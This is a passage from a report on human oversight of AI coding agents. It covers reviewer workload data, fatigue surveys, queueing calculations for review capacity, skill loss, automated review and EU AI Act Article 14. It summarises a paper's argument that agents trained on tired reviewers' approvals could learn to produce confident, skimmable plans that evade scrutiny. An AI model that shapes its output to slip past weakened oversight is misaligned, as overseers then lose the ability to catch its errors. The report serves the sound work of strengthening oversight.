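|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

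The load per reviewer roughly doubled, and so did the median reviewer's approvals without comment, while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful work and approved the rest quickly. It doesn't prove that people stopped checking, because an approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

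The percentages understate the increase in pull requests without human review because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its starting level, the number without human review rose about ninefold.

Other data suggest this company is not unusual. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for pull requests of every type, including those with no detected AI use. Pull requests with AI were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.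 Limited review may therefore depend as much on who submits the code, and how much they submit, as on whether AI wrote it.

### What a flat revert rate shows

At the company that doubled its output, reverts declined slightly as a share of pull requests. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused a problem. The merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which He, Agarwal and colleagues treat as essentially stable. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

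These results are good evidence against a sudden wave of changes so faulty that people noticed and removed them. They are much weaker evidence that review still worked, for several reasons:

- People revert only the errors they notice. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer errors.
- Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one.
- A stable share of a growing total means more reverts. At a constant 1%, an increase from 1,000 to 3,100 pull requests would raise the number of reverts from 10 to 31.
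- Code can work correctly but be hard to understand or change, and that cost may appear only months later.
- The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it can stay high because they have become more lenient.

He, Agarwal and colleagues also conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse, and they can't rule out some harm. A company that wanted to know more could choose 50 merged changes at random each month, half with human review and half without, and have an experienced developer examine each one closely. The developer could find defects that each route let through, including ones nobody had reported.

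The researchers also recommend that any target for output be accompanied by targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. The company should decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Otherwise, the busiest reviewers will in effect make that decision when they run out of time.

### How tired supervisors say they are

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies about "AI brain fry", its term for mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools (*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, 2026). People whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, *'AI brain fry' is real*, 2026).

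Separately, 14% of AI users said they had experienced such fatigue. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the question was whether they had *ever* experienced it, so a single afternoon of fatigue would count the same as months of it. ITPro gives the share as 26% in marketing and 18% in software engineering.

The survey compares different people at one time, so it can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may be more tired anyway and also have more AI to supervise. All the answers are self-reported, and BCG earns money advising companies on changes like the ones it recommends here, such as redesigning roles and training employees. The results fit what developers say in interviews, but they are too weak to set a limit for any one person.

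Survey respondents reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and much lower productivity with four or more. This does not show that a person can supervise three agents, because the survey counted tools, and one agent can require more review than several chatbots. O'Reilly also reports a rule of thumb from the programmer Steve Yegge, who recommends programming with agents for no more than four or five hours a day, but this is one person's advice.

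### Working out how many requests a person can handle

A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the load. In an example with invented numbers, one person oversees three agents, each agent asks for a decision six times an hour, and a review takes three minutes on average. That person receives 18 requests an hour and spends 54 minutes reviewing them.

The schedule seems to fit, with six minutes to spare, but requests don't arrive at even intervals. Several may come together, and one difficult review can hold up those behind it. Suppose that requests arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If *s* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the person's time that reviewing fills, the average time from a request's arrival to the decision is

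*W* = *s*/(1 − *u*)

With *s* = 3 minutes and *u* = 0.9, the average delay is 30 minutes, of which 27 are waiting. If each agent sent four requests an hour instead of six, reviewing would take 36 minutes of the hour and the average delay would fall to 7.5 minutes. Cutting requests by a third would therefore quadruple the person's free time and reduce the delay by three quarters.

| Arrangement | Requests per hour | Reviewing per person, per hour | Average time to a decision |
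|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, six requests each | 18 | 54 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Two agents, six requests each | 12 | 36 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Three agents, four requests each | 12 | 36 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Three agents, two-minute reviews | 18 | 36 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Three agents, two reviewers sharing one queue | 18 | 27 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Four agents, six requests each | 24 | 72 minutes | Keeps growing |

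With four agents, the person falls behind by four requests an hour and has about 32 undecided requests after an eight-hour day.

Running fewer agents is the simplest remedy, but the company gets less done. Reducing the number of requests has less of a downside if it removes only requests for harmless actions, which is the purpose of sorting actions in advance. Adding a second reviewer shortens the delay most in this example, but it takes up another person's time, and both reviewers need to understand the work.

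Shortening reviews is the most tempting option and the riskiest. A direct link to the fare conditions can save a minute without making the check worse, but a reviewer who feels rushed can also save that minute by not reading them. Suppose one request in 20 contains an error, and rushing lowers the catch rate from 60% to 40%. Over six hours, the queue would look much better, but the number of missed errors would rise from about two to about three.

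The formula can also be turned around to find how many requests an hour one person can take for a chosen delay:

maximum requests per hour = 60/*s* − 60/*W*

If reviews take three minutes and the average time from request to decision is to be 10 minutes, one person can handle 14 requests an hour, which takes 42 minutes of review. The company should base the review time, *s*, on reviews that catch errors, including some from late in the day. Basing it on the fastest reviews would leave too little time to check requests properly.

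All of this assumes that new requests keep arriving while others wait, as they do when agents submit finished work and start something else. At 18 requests an hour and an average of 30 minutes to a decision, an average of nine requests are outstanding at any time. If each of the three agents stops until it gets an answer, no more than three can be outstanding. If an agent also works for 10 minutes on average between one answer and its next request, with random variation, the average time to a decision is only about 4.6 minutes and the reviewer is busy for about 37 minutes an hour. But the agents spend nearly a third of their time waiting, so they make about 12 requests an hour instead of 18. A manager who looked only at the queue would miss this lost time.

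### Losing the skill that review depends on

Over months, people who hand their work to agents may lose the ability to judge it, or never develop it. An experienced developer may forget skills they no longer practise, and a new one may never learn them. The developer who released a feature in Go after a month is like a new developer in that language.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which sustained use of AI was associated with lost skills, weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. Some of this evidence comes from recordings of brain activity, which showed reduced connectivity while people wrote essays with a language model. Their brains may have been less active because they had less to do, and the recordings don't show that the same people would later be worse at finding a mistake in someone else's essay. The older experiment by Endsley and Kiris has a similar limit, because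 it concerned a loss of awareness during one task rather than a loss of skill over months.

The way someone reviews also matters, because reading code carefully is itself practice. He, Agarwal and colleagues note that code review spreads knowledge among developers as well as catching defects. A reviewer who works through ten changes a week and explains what is wrong with them may keep much of their skill, while one who approves 40 without comment probably won't. Too heavy a weekly load could therefore leave a reviewer less skilled a year later.

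An organisation with enough reviewers could test this by randomly assigning half of them to do some of the underlying work without AI every week, while the other half only reviewed. Both groups would review work containing the same kinds of planted errors and complete a short task unaided, once before the change and again six months after it. If the reviewing-only group fell behind on both, the practice would be worth the time it takes. If that group fell behind only on the unaided task, its members would have lost a skill that their reviews didn't depend on.

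### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It runs as follows:

1. Agents are too flexible to test in every situation, and people can't reliably catch errors from the final output alone, so someone must judge the agent's actions as it works.
2. That person needs to understand the task, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it.
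3. Using agents gives people fewer chances to practise these abilities, and long runs of success give them little reason to stay alert.
4. People are therefore least prepared to step in when the agent most needs correcting.
5. Developers may then train agents on users' approvals. If tired people approve confident plans that are easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce more of them, and review will get harder still.

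Decades of research on automation support the third and fourth steps. The first is too strong for many everyday tasks, since a person can safely check a reversible edit afterwards. The fifth is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it happening in a deployed agent, and the paper itself calls it a potential loop. The slogan also attributes to oversight a harm that may come from delegation. If people lose skill because the agent does the work, careful reviewing could help reduce that loss.

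In the paper, Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The shortcuts described above suggest that people do adapt, but mainly by getting through the work faster.

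A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors agree that these help, but say that a tired person still needs attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that no interface can fix a session that is too long. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The authors reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't guarantee it if those people approve work they haven't examined.

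Many of their remedies concern how an organisation arranges the work. They suit different spans of time, and each has a price.

| Span | Remedy | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Enforced breaks, and related actions grouped into one review | Agents wait longer for an answer |
| Working week | Rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running or high-stakes work | More people must know the work, and each handover takes time |
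| Working week | Reviewers who don't benefit from approving, and no targets that reward sheer volume | Lower output by the usual measures |
| Months | Regular work without AI, and retraining | Half a day a week is a tenth of a person's time |

The paper also suggests planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a rotation or retraining. This would tie workload to how well someone is reviewing, which a fixed limit on hours can't do. But it is a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges. The paper does not test these remedies, so an organisation should try them one or two at a time and measure the catch rate.

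### Giving some of the review to machines

If people can't keep up, another option is to have machines do part of the reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues accept this for properties that can be checked without judgement. A program can confirm that a fare is below £200 or that the return date is a Sunday, without becoming less accurate over many bookings.

The case for going further is that overloaded people are a poor standard of comparison. In Anthropic's study, the automatic classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers. In the capacity example, if a machine safely handled six of the 18 hourly requests, the average delay would fall from 30 minutes to 7.5, and reviewers would have more time for the other 12. The company that doubled its output could hardly have kept reviewing everything by hand without many more reviewers.

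The case against having an AI review work first is that human reviewers would see only the hardest items and get less of the routine practice that helps people recognise what is unusual. They might also relax when an AI has already approved something. He, Agarwal and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated code reviewers, so a company may not know what its automated reviewer misses.

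Having people review a random sample of the machine's approvals would help with both problems. At a 5% sampling rate, 1,000 approvals would add 50 reviews, or two and a half hours at three minutes each. The sample would give reviewers some ordinary cases to practise on and show what kinds of error the machine lets through. Finding rare errors would need a larger sample, and a person should still review every serious, irreversible action.

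### What Article 14 requires

For some systems, human oversight will be a legal duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
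- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what the organisation uses it for. Acting on its own is not enough to make an agent that books flights or writes code high-risk.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

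Article 14 sets no maximum workload and no minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues observe that rules of this kind give little indication of whether a person can realistically do everything required at each decision. A reviewer with 54 minutes of requests in every hour could have a stop button, full training and the authority to overrule the system, but too little time to work out when to use them. An organisation preparing for 2027 would therefore benefit from recording how many decisions each overseer makes, how long they have for each one, and how many planted errors they catch at that pace.
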